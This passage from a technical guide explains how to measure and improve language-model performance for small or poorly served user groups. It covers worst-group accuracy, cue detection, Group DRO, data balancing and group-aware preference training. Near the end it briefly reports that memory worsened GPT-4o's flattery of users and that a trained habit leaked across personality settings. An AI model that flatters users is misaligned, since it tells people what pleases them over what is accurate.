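If the test data record each prompt's group, the developer can calculate the success rate for each group. The lowest of these rates is called worst-group accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) specifies that this measure covers only subgroups that someone defined beforehand.

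Worst-group accuracy can be far below the average. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise toxic comments in a public dataset called CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 92.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was 59.0%. Each of the 16 groups combined one of eight identities mentioned in the comments, such as Muslim or female, with one of the two correct labels, toxic or not toxic. Splitting by label matters because a model that treats any mention of Muslims as toxic will do well on toxic comments about them and badly on harmless ones. A single score for all comments that mention Muslims could hide the errors on harmless comments.

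The lowest of many group scores is low partly by chance. If 20 groups all have a true success rate of 80% and the developer tests 100 prompts from each, the worst group will score about 72.5% on average. The developer can remove this bias by choosing the worst group with half of the data and measuring its success rate with the other half. Some groups also ask harder questions, so comparing a low score with another model's score on the same prompts makes it easier to interpret.

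### A fall that two breakdowns missed

A breakdown of scores can still be too coarse to reveal some failures. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) studied bias spillover, in which training a model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about another. They used direct preference optimisation to reduce gender bias in three language models, then tested the models for bias on nine attributes, including age, disability and physical appearance.

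The questions came from BBQ, a standard bias test. Half of them can't be answered from the text. In one example, parents must choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who the bad teacher is. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include extra details that make one person the right answer.

Average accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. The table shows the change in percentage points for questions about physical appearance.

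| Model | All questions | Not enough information | Enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Breaking the results down by attribute alone or by type of question alone would have shown only improvements. Average accuracy on questions without enough information rose by about three points in each model. The fall in accuracy appeared only when the researchers broke the results down by both. In Llama, accuracy on questions without enough information also fell significantly for disability and sexual orientation.

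Scores fell on one half of the questions and rose by more on the other half. Paraschou and colleagues compare this result to Simpson's paradox, although the pooled trend was not reversed in every subgroup. A single change could explain both the fall and the rise. If training made the models more likely to name a person when appearance was involved, they would do better when the text supported an answer and worse when it did not.

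Accuracy is an imperfect measure of bias because a wrong answer may name either person. Mistral's figures also leave out answers in the wrong format, which were more common before training. Counting those as wrong would reduce its 11-point fall to about 8 points. The results show a harmful change in language models that the average concealed, but they do not show that any group of users received worse answers, because the groups in this study are people described in the questions.

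### Matched prompts

A developer who suspects a cue can test it by writing two versions of each prompt that differ only in that cue. The average difference in success between the versions estimates the cue's effect. Differences in what groups ask about don't bias this estimate, because both versions of a prompt make the same request.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) kept each prompt the same and varied only the user's stored name. The researchers considered several responses to each prompt to allow for random variation. The method can detect differences in the answers, but it can't determine how they affect people's lives.

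Rewriting a prompt may change more than the intended cue. To address this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge the rewritten cases too in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a follow-up to their earlier study of medical messages. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or uncertain. Ten physicians and five language models then answered the same three questions about care as in the earlier study. No physician saw two versions of the same case, and the majority view of three physicians on the original served as the right answer.

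On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone was colourful. The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for both versions. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewriting.

| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
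|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' row is less informative than it looks because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians did not change their minds. The models' losses are better evidence. The physicians' unchanged decisions make it less likely that the rewriting turned these cases into different medical problems, although Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged decision doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent. All five models are more than a year old.

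The result can also depend on whether a model judges the two versions together or separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets in Standard American English and African American English. Several differences in how models rated the writers' traits were larger when the models judged both tweets together. Separate judgements are closer to what a chatbot's users experience, while side-by-side judgements are more relevant when a language model compares answers to produce preference data.

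A developer can also build a test set in which a known cue points to the wrong answer. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) did this for three text-classification tasks, each with three ways of creating the misleading pattern. It compared ordinary average-loss training with a method designed to ignore unstable cues. In all nine cases, ordinary training scored higher when the pattern held, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and lower when it was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, so a developer who tested only on data where the pattern held would have chosen the less robust model every time.

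Matched prompts and reversed cues can only test what the developer thinks of. They also test one cue at a time, whereas real members of a group may differ from other users in many ways at once.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data were usually also more accurate on unfamiliar data. This suggests that cues like these are not common in practice, because they should often make models with higher scores on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. They trained more than 3,000 models, mainly on images, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data, such as photographs from a different source. The points usually fell close to a rising straight line. Accuracy on the shifted data was often lower, but it could be predicted from accuracy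 on the familiar data.

The axes used a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a point on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, the plotted points can follow a straight line even when accuracies approach 100%.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Models that recognised tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue images from the hospitals they were trained on were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. Other researchers still often took the general pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations were rare.

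### Searching for examples where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging can produce the trend in which models that are more accurate on the original distribution are also more accurate on shifted data. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test data for a subset on which this trend reverses. It needs the correct answers and a large collection of models trained on the same data, but no group labels or suspected cue.

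The search starts with a table Z with a row for each model and a column for each test example. The entry Z_ij is 1 if model i gets example j right and 0 otherwise. In this invented case, four models answer six shifted examples.

| Model | Familiar data | Examples 1–4 | Examples 5–6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 right | 2 right | 50% |
| B | 70% | 2 right | 1 right | 50% |
| C | 80% | 3 right | 1 right | 67% |
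| D | 90% | 4 right | 0 right | 67% |

Over all six examples, the models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. On examples 5 and 6, they do worse. To find such examples automatically, let s_j be 1 if the subset includes example j and 0 otherwise. Model i's accuracy on a subset of S examples is

b_i = Σ_j s_j · Z_ij / S

OODSelect looks for the subset of size S that gives the lowest correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar data and b (both on the probit scale). Trying every subset is impossible, so the method lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all of them gradually to minimise

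correlation + λ · (S − Σ_j s_j)²

The second term, whose weight is λ, keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset for which Salaudeen and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.3 or below. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| Test data | Share in subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
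|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects from mixed sources (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The result for CivilComments is the most relevant to language models and one of the clearest. On 25,000 of the 52,823 comments, models with higher accuracy on familiar data consistently did worse. The results for the sketches and for hospital 5 are weak because the correlation becomes positive when it is calculated from ranks, although Salaudeen and colleagues write that using ranks left their conclusions unchanged.

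When better models do worse on a large subset, a smaller group of examples within it can cause the decline while many others make little difference. In the invented table, if we added a seventh example that every model gets right to the subset containing examples 5 and 6, accuracy on the larger subset would still fall from model A to model D. Likewise, the X-ray result does not mean that better models did worse on each of the 55,000 selected images.

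### Whether a search will always find something

A search through so many possible subsets might produce a downward slope by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models into three sets. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, another 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the selected examples had merely matched random errors of the first set of models, the slope should have disappeared in the last set, but it persisted. For X-rays, it also persisted when the first and last sets came from different families of network, though its strength changed.

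Random subsets kept a positive correlation, so reducing the amount of data does not cause the reversal. Small subsets of the hardest examples, those that the most models got wrong, usually had a correlation near zero, so the method doesn't simply select difficult examples.

These controls rule out chance better than they rule out incorrect labels. If a test set labels a harmless comment as toxic, better models will more often call it harmless and be marked wrong, which produces a downward slope without any spurious feature. The comparison with the hardest examples does not exclude this, because examples that nearly every model gets wrong leave little variation to correlate with anything. Labelling errors could plausibly explain a small subset like the 6% of sketches, but they are less likely to explain half of CivilComments. Checking this would require reading the selected examples.

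The subsets are hard to interpret. The X-ray subset differed from the full dataset in patients' sex and race and contained more cases of certain conditions around the lungs, but most of the datasets have no such information. When the researchers asked language and vision models what the selected images had in common, the answers were inconsistent. In the abstract of the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude cautiously that the rising line "can be an artifact" of combining different examples, and the evidence supports this well.

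OODSelect would be hard to apply to a chatbot because it required between 710 and 4,200 trained models per dataset, and a developer has far fewer finished chatbots to compare. When Salaudeen and colleagues evaluated general-purpose vision-language models on the image subsets, the correlations were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They don't interpret this as robustness, since those models had not been trained specifically on the familiar data, or may have seen all of the data. A negative correlation also describes a trend across models, so it doesn't show that any particular model fails on the subset.

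### Finding and checking cues in text

The method in *UNMASK* produces cues that a person can read. A language model looks at training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. One such program might check whether a sentence contains "never". Ravuru and Srivastava then put each pattern through three checks:

1. The pattern must be associated with a label after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and again in a separate part of the data.
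2. The trained model must predict that label too often on examples where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. The model's prediction must change when an edit removes the pattern and preserves the meaning.

For the last check, GPT-4o edits the text to remove the pattern, the short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model judges whether the correct label is still the same. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

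The researchers applied this to models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the first check, including word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second. BERT relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten, but neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model uses it.

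The result for film reviews was negative. Words such as "excellent" are correlated with favourable labels, but BERT's predictions hardly changed when an edit removed such words and kept the sentiment. None of the 13 testable word patterns passed the last check.

On CivilComments, without access to the identity labels, the method found patterns that mentioned six of the eight identities, but it missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity returned only insults. A developer could run programs like these on prompts from different user groups and count how often each group's prompts trigger a cue.

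The researchers also searched RewardBench 2, a set of better and worse answers for testing reward models. In the safety questions, answers with an apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being preferred. In other parts of the benchmark, length, headings and an instructive opening phrase were associated with preference. The researchers did not check whether any reward model relied on these patterns, so the findings describe only the benchmark. Some of the patterns may not be spurious, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

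The method can detect only cues that a short program can express, so it misses cues such as a topic or a general style. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that an edit may alter other properties of a text, and that removing several patterns together overstates the effect of each.

### Bounding the damage from hidden variables

Some differences between users don't show in the text they write. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) calculate how much these differences could distort an estimate of a model's performance. In their setting, a developer has graded examples from one population and ungraded texts from another. The standard adjustment weights each graded example by how common its kind of text is in the second population relative to the first. It misses anything about the writer that the text doesn't reveal, and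 any detail lost when a model converts the text to numbers.

Their bound on the error in the new population is

worst-case error = adjusted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The developer can calculate σ, which measures how badly the text predicts the model's errors, and ν, which measures how uneven the weights are. The other three describe the hidden variables. C_Y is larger if they would help predict the errors, C_D is larger if they would change the weights, and ρ is larger if the two effects coincide.

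The group at the start of this section provides an example. Suppose that nothing in the text reveals who belongs to it, and that the developer wants to know the error rate for that group alone. The average error is 20.2%, and the weights based on text are all 1. The correct weights would be 100 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else, so

C_D · ν = √(100 − 1) ≈ 9.95

The group's error rate is 20 points higher than everyone else's, so

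C_Y · σ = 0.2 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0199

Here ρ is 1 because group membership accounts for both effects. The bound adds 9.95 × 0.0199, or 19.8 percentage points, to the average error, which gives 40%, the group's true error rate.

This calculation used the group's share and its error rate, which the developer doesn't know. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a known variable, measuring its effect and using the result as a guide to plausible values. That is reasonable, but the unknown variables may have stronger effects than the known ones.

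In one experiment, the researchers estimated GPT-4.1's performance on altered versions of competition maths problems. The standard adjustment overestimated it, especially when the alterations required different reasoning. The bound matched the true performance once the researchers assumed strong enough hidden variables. This is limited evidence for the method, because they already knew the true performance, and a bound that widens as the assumed hidden variables get stronger will eventually reach any poorer result.

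Other methods estimate accuracy on ungraded data from a model's outputs, such as its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods failed when strong spurious correlations defined the subgroups, but worked when the subgroups were ordinary categories of object. One likely reason is that a model can be just as confident when a shortcut misleads it as when the shortcut works.

### Groups missing from the test data

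A test can't measure success in a group it does not include. OODSelect can choose only from the examples it has, and *UNMASK* proposes patterns only from texts it has processed. The bound from Lin and colleagues assumes that every kind of user in the new population had some chance of appearing in the graded data. As a group's share of that data approaches zero, the correct weight for its members grows without limit, and so does the bound.

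Small groups can be missing from a test set by chance. A group that supplies one prompt in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random test set of 10,000 prompts, and will probably contribute only one or two prompts if it is present. Groups can also be missing because of the failure itself, since people who get poor answers may stop using the chatbot and so stop appearing in its logs.

A developer can use similarity scores like those Seegmiller and Preum calculated to detect new prompts that look unlike the test set, although in their study similarity poorly predicted how often a model lost. Matched prompts can imitate a missing group, but may do so inaccurately. Asking members of the group to supply prompts and judge the answers is more reliable, but the developer first has to know that the group exists. About 80 prompts per version would usually be enough to detect a 20-point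 fall.

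## Training methods that protect smaller groups

A developer who finds that a model serves a group badly can give that group more weight in training. Average-loss training weights each group's error by the group's share of the data, but the developer can choose other weights.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, usually shortened to Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. Training looks for the model weights that minimise

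max_g L_g

where L_g is again the mean error in group g. The long name refers to a more general method, which *RobustDebias* (2026) applies to language models. The developer defines a set of data distributions that the model might meet and minimises the loss under the worst of them. In Group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture is worse than one made up entirely of the worst-served group.

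The usual algorithm shifts weight between groups gradually. Each group has a weight q_g, and training repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by e^(η · L_g), where η controls the speed, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
2. Update the model to reduce Σ_g q_g · L_g.

In the earlier example of long and short answers, group A supplied 90% of the prompts and mostly preferred long answers, group B mostly preferred short ones, and the prompts didn't show which group a user belonged to. Suppose the model starts by always giving long answers, and the group weights start at 90% and 10%. If the loss is the share of people who don't get the answer they prefer, it is 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. With η set to 1, each round multiplies B's odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After four rounds, B's weight has risen from 10% to 45%. Once B's weight is above 40%, short answers have a lower weighted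 loss than long ones, so the model starts to shorten its answers. A's loss then grows, and A regains some weight.

If the model gives the longer answer with probability t, it satisfies 30% + 40% · t of group A and 80% − 60% · t of group B. The two shares are equal, at 50%, when t is one half, and any change in t from there makes one group worse off.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
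| Always longer (lowest average loss) | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| Longer half the time (lowest worst-group loss) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Longer for A, shorter for B | 70% | 80% | 71% |

Group DRO raises B's satisfaction by 30 points and lowers A's by 20, and the average falls from 65% to 50%. Choosing each answer by coin toss would have given the same result. Telling the model which group the user belongs to raises B's satisfaction by another 30 points and returns A's to 70%. Reweighting can't supply this missing information, though it can change which group its absence harms.

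Group DRO works much better when one rule can serve every group. In another example above, a spurious feature predicted the better answer 90% of the time in the large group and 50% of the time in the small one, while the core feature predicted it 85% of the time in both. Group DRO favors the core feature, which lowers accuracy in the large group by five points. The small group's weight only has to rise from 10% to just over 12.5% for the core feature to have the higher weighted accuracy.

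A high loss doesn't always mean that a model could serve the group better. In the earlier example, experts chose the more accurate answer 55% of the time and beginners chose at random. No reward model can predict random choices, and the beginners' loss is lowest when every answer gets the same score. Group DRO would therefore score all answers equally and discard the information about accuracy in the experts' choices. A developer can reduce this problem by subtracting the lowest loss that a model trained for each group alone can reach from that group's loss.

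Large networks pose a different problem because they can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, the training loss is then near zero in every group, so Group DRO has no high-loss group to emphasise, even though the model still fails on new prompts from the small groups. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training and validation example. Jiang and colleagues add that it frequently lowers overall accuracy or makes results more variable.

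### Breaking the link between a cue and the answer

Balancing the data is a simpler remedy for a misleading cue. Suppose a training set has 1,000 requests that contain the word "kill" and 1,000 that don't. An assistant should refuse 900 of the requests with the word and 100 of those without it, so the word predicts refusal 90% of the time. Sorting the requests by whether they contain the word and whether the assistant should refuse them gives four cells, two with 900 examples and two with 100.

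*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to balance a dataset. Subsetting, also called downsampling, would keep 100 requests from each cell and discard the other 1,600. Upsampling would draw equally often from each cell, so each harmless request with "kill" would appear nine times as often as each dangerous one. Upweighting would multiply the loss on the rarer requests by nine, which on average has the same effect as upsampling. After any of these changes, the word no longer predicts refusal. Tie training, described earlier, applies a similar idea to preference pairs.

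Discarding 80% of the data can be reasonable despite the loss. Repeating rare examples instead adds no new ones, and a large model can memorise them. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that upsampling and upweighting can raise worst-group accuracy at first and then lower it later in training.

Each cell in this example is a combination of a cue and the right answer, not a group of people. Giving administrators and the general public equal weight would not by itself make "kill" uninformative.

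Developers often don't know which cue to balance. Just Train Twice, a method for this situation, trains a model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The first model usually learns the shortcut early, so many of its mistakes are exceptions to the shortcut. Some are mislabeled examples, which also get extra weight.

Last-layer retraining uses a small set of held-out examples to refit only a trained network's final layer, which converts internal features into an answer. This can help because average-loss training often produces both core and spurious features but gives the spurious ones too much weight in that layer. In the original version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out set contains equal numbers of examples from every group.

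Researchers had been surprised to find that retraining the final layer could help even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that it helped because the features behaved differently on unseen examples, but their experiments didn't support this. They found that better group balance explained most of the benefit. When the held-out set had the same balance as the training set, retraining the final layer brought no improvement over ordinary training.

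Some variants improve the balance without group labels. One weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γ · p), where p is the probability that the first model assigned to the correct answer. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9, so examples that don't fit a shortcut gain influence.

### Tests on pooled text

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on text classifiers trained on data from two sources. In training, the label of interest, such as a mention of drug abuse in a clinical note, was about four times as common in one source as in the other. The test reversed the ratio. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed data, averaged over five runs.

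| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Just Train Twice | 87% | 38% | 49% | 58% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Every method in the table, including average-loss training, drew equally from both sources in each training batch, so equal representation of the sources was not enough. Upsampling and downsampling helped because they also removed the correlation between source and label. They improved worst-group accuracy on a second collection of datasets as well, where sex, race or genre replaced source. Most of the more complicated methods produced small or inconsistent gains.

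The experiment had only two sources and two labels. Tan and colleagues warn that balancing becomes much harder with hundreds of rare categories, because the rarest category limits how much data remains. A developer with many small user groups would soon face this problem.

Last-layer retraining did better on CivilComments, the collection of toxic and harmless comments. Ravuru and Srivastava used the short programs from their cue-finding method to sort the comments into groups, then retrained BERT's final layer on a balanced selection. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%.

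They compare this with 70.1%, which earlier researchers reported for BERT with groups labelled by hand, and conclude that programs can replace hand labels. The gain over ordinary training supports this conclusion, but the comparison with hand labels is loose because they took the 70.1% from the earlier paper without rerunning the experiment. According to Hill and colleagues, the earlier researchers also merged all the identities into a single attribute, so their worst-group score was the lowest of fewer scores.

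Retraining BERT's final layer failed on another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. The best method on this task trained BERT together with a small model that could detect only the spurious patterns. Because the small model already accounted for those patterns, training pushed BERT less toward learning them. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts. On CivilComments, joint training did worse than retraining the final layer.

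A method that raises a model's score for one group can also harm that group. Ravuru and Srivastava tried a related method with two sets of patterns, one that included mentions of identities and one that contained only insults. For all eight identities, the first set made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. People in those groups would see fewer harmless comments wrongly flagged and more abuse let through.

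### Whether any method reliably wins

Researchers often describe average-loss training as hard to beat. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) cite two studies in which it was surprisingly robust after careful tuning. They also show that the alternatives rank differently across benchmarks. The best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, 72.5%, although it gave no average gain in Tan and colleagues' tests.

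Bell and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences in how much a spurious correlation contributes to each task's difficulty. They measure this by how much more probability a reweighted model gives to the right answers in the worst group than an ordinary model does. They recommend using this measure to find benchmarks similar to one's own data, then choosing a method that works on those benchmarks.

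The evidence supports the claim that no single method is best everywhere. But upsampling and downsampling beat average-loss training on all three pooled text datasets, which contradicts the stronger claim that nothing consistently beats it. Researchers also continue to report large gains from new methods. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a suspected cue in ordinary language, locate it in the model's internal features and remove its influence. They report that this improves worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by over 20% compared with average-loss training.

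Most of these experiments used small classifiers. A test on larger language models gives reason for caution about worst-group gains, though it changed the models' instructions rather than their weights. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used software to search for prompts that would help Gemma 3 12B classify text. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy (averaged over toxic and harmless comments) by 1.9 percentage points. If none of the 36 prompts were better than the original, the best would still show an average gain of 2.7 points by chance.

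Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, originally the lowest, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both the change in worst-group accuracy and the gain for the group that was worst at the start.

The improvements also depended on the model. Four prompts had produced statistically significant gains with Gemma for the group that initially had the worst results, but none carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts caused significant losses. Retraining a model might produce more durable gains than rewording its instructions, but a developer would need to check this again each time they changed models.

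### Preference training for groups that disagree

Balancing cues doesn't help when people want different answers. Several methods instead change preference training, and they differ in what they optimise and what information about users they require.

| Method | What training aims for | Group information |
|---|---|---|
| Group robust preference optimisation | Lowest possible loss for the group with the highest preference-training loss | Needed in training |
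| MaxMin-RLHF | Highest possible reward for the group with the lowest reward | Needed in training, or estimated by clustering |
| SharedRep-RLHF | The same, using reward models with shared features | Needed in training, or estimated by clustering |
| MixDPO | A good average fit, allowing preferences to vary in strength | None |
| GLHF | For every group, answers that no fixed mix of answers beats by much | Needed in training and in use |

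The first method applies the idea behind Group DRO to preference comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward model r_u to each group u and then trains one assistant to maximise

min_u [average r_u − β · distance from the reference model]

The assistant never learns who is asking, so in the length example it still can't satisfy more than 50% of both groups.

Comparisons also don't determine where zero lies on each group's reward scale. Adding ten points to the reward for every answer in one group leaves all its predicted choices unchanged, but it may stop that group from having the lowest reward. In the length example, A's reward model scores the longer answer 0.85 higher, and B's scores the shorter answer 1.39 higher. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, an assistant trained on rewards centred on zero gives the longer answer half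 the time. If each group's less popular answer scores zero instead, the assistant gives the longer answer 62% of the time, and B's satisfaction falls from 50% to 43%. Developers therefore have to decide how to compare rewards between groups.

MaxMin-RLHF also works poorly for the smallest groups, which need it most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment in which the majority preferred positive film reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the population. Below that share, the minority's reward model had too few comparisons to learn from.

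Their alternative assumes that groups value many of the same traits but to different degrees. It writes each group's reward weights as

θ_u = B · w_u

where B describes a small number of traits and w_u records how much group u values each of them. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate B. With 4,000 features and eight traits, for example, a small group's own comparisons would mainly have to determine eight numbers instead of 4,000. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, and report win-rate gains of up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

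The entries of w_u can't be negative, so the model needs a separate trait to represent a group's dislike of something the majority likes. If few people share that dislike, the pooled comparisons may contain too little information to learn the trait. The method should help most when a small group values the same traits as other users but gives them unusual weights.

MixDPO needs no group labels because it treats the strength of a preference as unknown. Ordinary direct preference optimisation uses one number, β, to convert a difference in scores into a probability. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, use a range of values for β and minimise

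−log(average over β of σ(β · Δr))

where Δr is the preferred answer's lead in score. Training learns the range of β along with the model. On Pythia-2.8B, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, overall performance improved by 11.2 points. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from more than 1,500 people, the preferred answers' average lead also rose when every subgroup counted equally.

These leads are differences in log-probability, so the average can rise because a model has become more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly. MixDPO also can't represent opposite preferences, because β is always positive and so the answer with the higher score always has more than a 50% chance of winning. In the length example, it would still favour longer answers for everyone.

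One of the two distributions that Imai and colleagues use for β also poses a risk to small groups. When ordinary direct preference optimisation gets a pair badly wrong, the size of the correction approaches a constant. With this distribution, the correction eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/|Δr|. This protects training from careless choices, but a small group's consistent disagreement with the majority can look the same as carelessness and so be discounted too. The experiments covered only two models, the larger of which was Pythia-2.8B.

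### Guarantees for every group

The methods above that focus on the worst-off group can neglect everyone else once that group's result stops improving. Brodkey and colleagues aim for a good result in every group, measured against the best result that any fixed mix of answers could achieve for that group. In their coffee test, described earlier, the worst-off group did better with this approach than with the pooled methods.

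Smaller groups are harder to protect when groups overlap. Someone may be a beginner, a Hindi speaker and a heavy user, but the assistant can give that person only one answer at a time. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 yes-or-no characteristics would require up to 1,048,576 models, most with hardly any data. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) instead keeps a mix of answers for each group. When a person compares answers, GLHF combines the mixes for that person's groups and updates them all from the result.

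For a group with share p_k, after T comparisons from different people, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((m − 1) · log K / (T · p_k))

where m is the number of candidate answers and K the number of groups. (This leaves out some smaller terms and assumes that the method chooses which answers to compare.) Adding groups costs little because K appears only inside a logarithm. Small groups remain expensive, since a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as a group with 10%.

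The guarantee improves when group membership strongly predicts what people want. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, the level of the best fixed mix. If membership is unrelated to preferences, no algorithm can guarantee more than the best pooled method.

The theory covers only one prompt with a fixed list of answers, while a chatbot has to write its own answers to a wide range of prompts. The experiments, which were similarly limited, show that group information can be valuable, but they do not yet show how well the method would work in training a large language model.

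### Learning what the user wants

A chatbot can get the missing information from a setting, from its memory of earlier conversations or by asking. In the length example, let q be the chance that the user belongs to group B. Finding out the user's group before answering raises the chance of satisfying that person by the smaller of

0.6 · q and 0.4 · (1 − q)

When q is 10%, a clarifying question is worth six percentage points, which may not justify the interruption. Its value peaks at 24 points when q is 40%, where the model would otherwise switch to short answers. A question is therefore most useful when the available clues do not clearly favor either of two answers.

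Asking users what they prefer is better than asking which group they belong to. Even a model that is given everyone's group satisfies only 71% of people, because three in ten members of A and two in ten members of B don't share their group's usual preference. A setting for short or long answers could satisfy nearly everyone, and it reveals much less about a person than age, nationality or profession would.

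Memory saves users from repeating a preference, but the company has to keep personal information, which may include details about health, religion or money. People who decline memory still get the default answer. If members of a small group are more likely to decline, personalisation could leave many of them no better off.

An assistant that infers preferences from indirect clues will sometimes stereotype people. In the earlier example, members of A who typed in lower case could get short answers that most of them didn't want. More information can also lower accuracy when the right answer is the same for everyone. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered science questions less accurately after reading certain biographies. A developer can limit this damage by letting stored information affect the length, units or style of an answer, and testing that it doesn't change the facts.

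Flattery is harder to separate from good personalisation, because an assistant that remembers a user's opinions can tailor its agreement to them. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases. The goblin metaphors were rewarded under one optional personality but also appeared in responses to people who had never chosen it. A developer who trains a model for different settings therefore also has to test whether habits learned in one setting appear in others.

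### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Suitable remedy | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Examples that break the link between cue and answer | More data with the same correlation |
| Conflicting preferences | A setting, a question or another reliable clue to what the user wants | More weight for one group |
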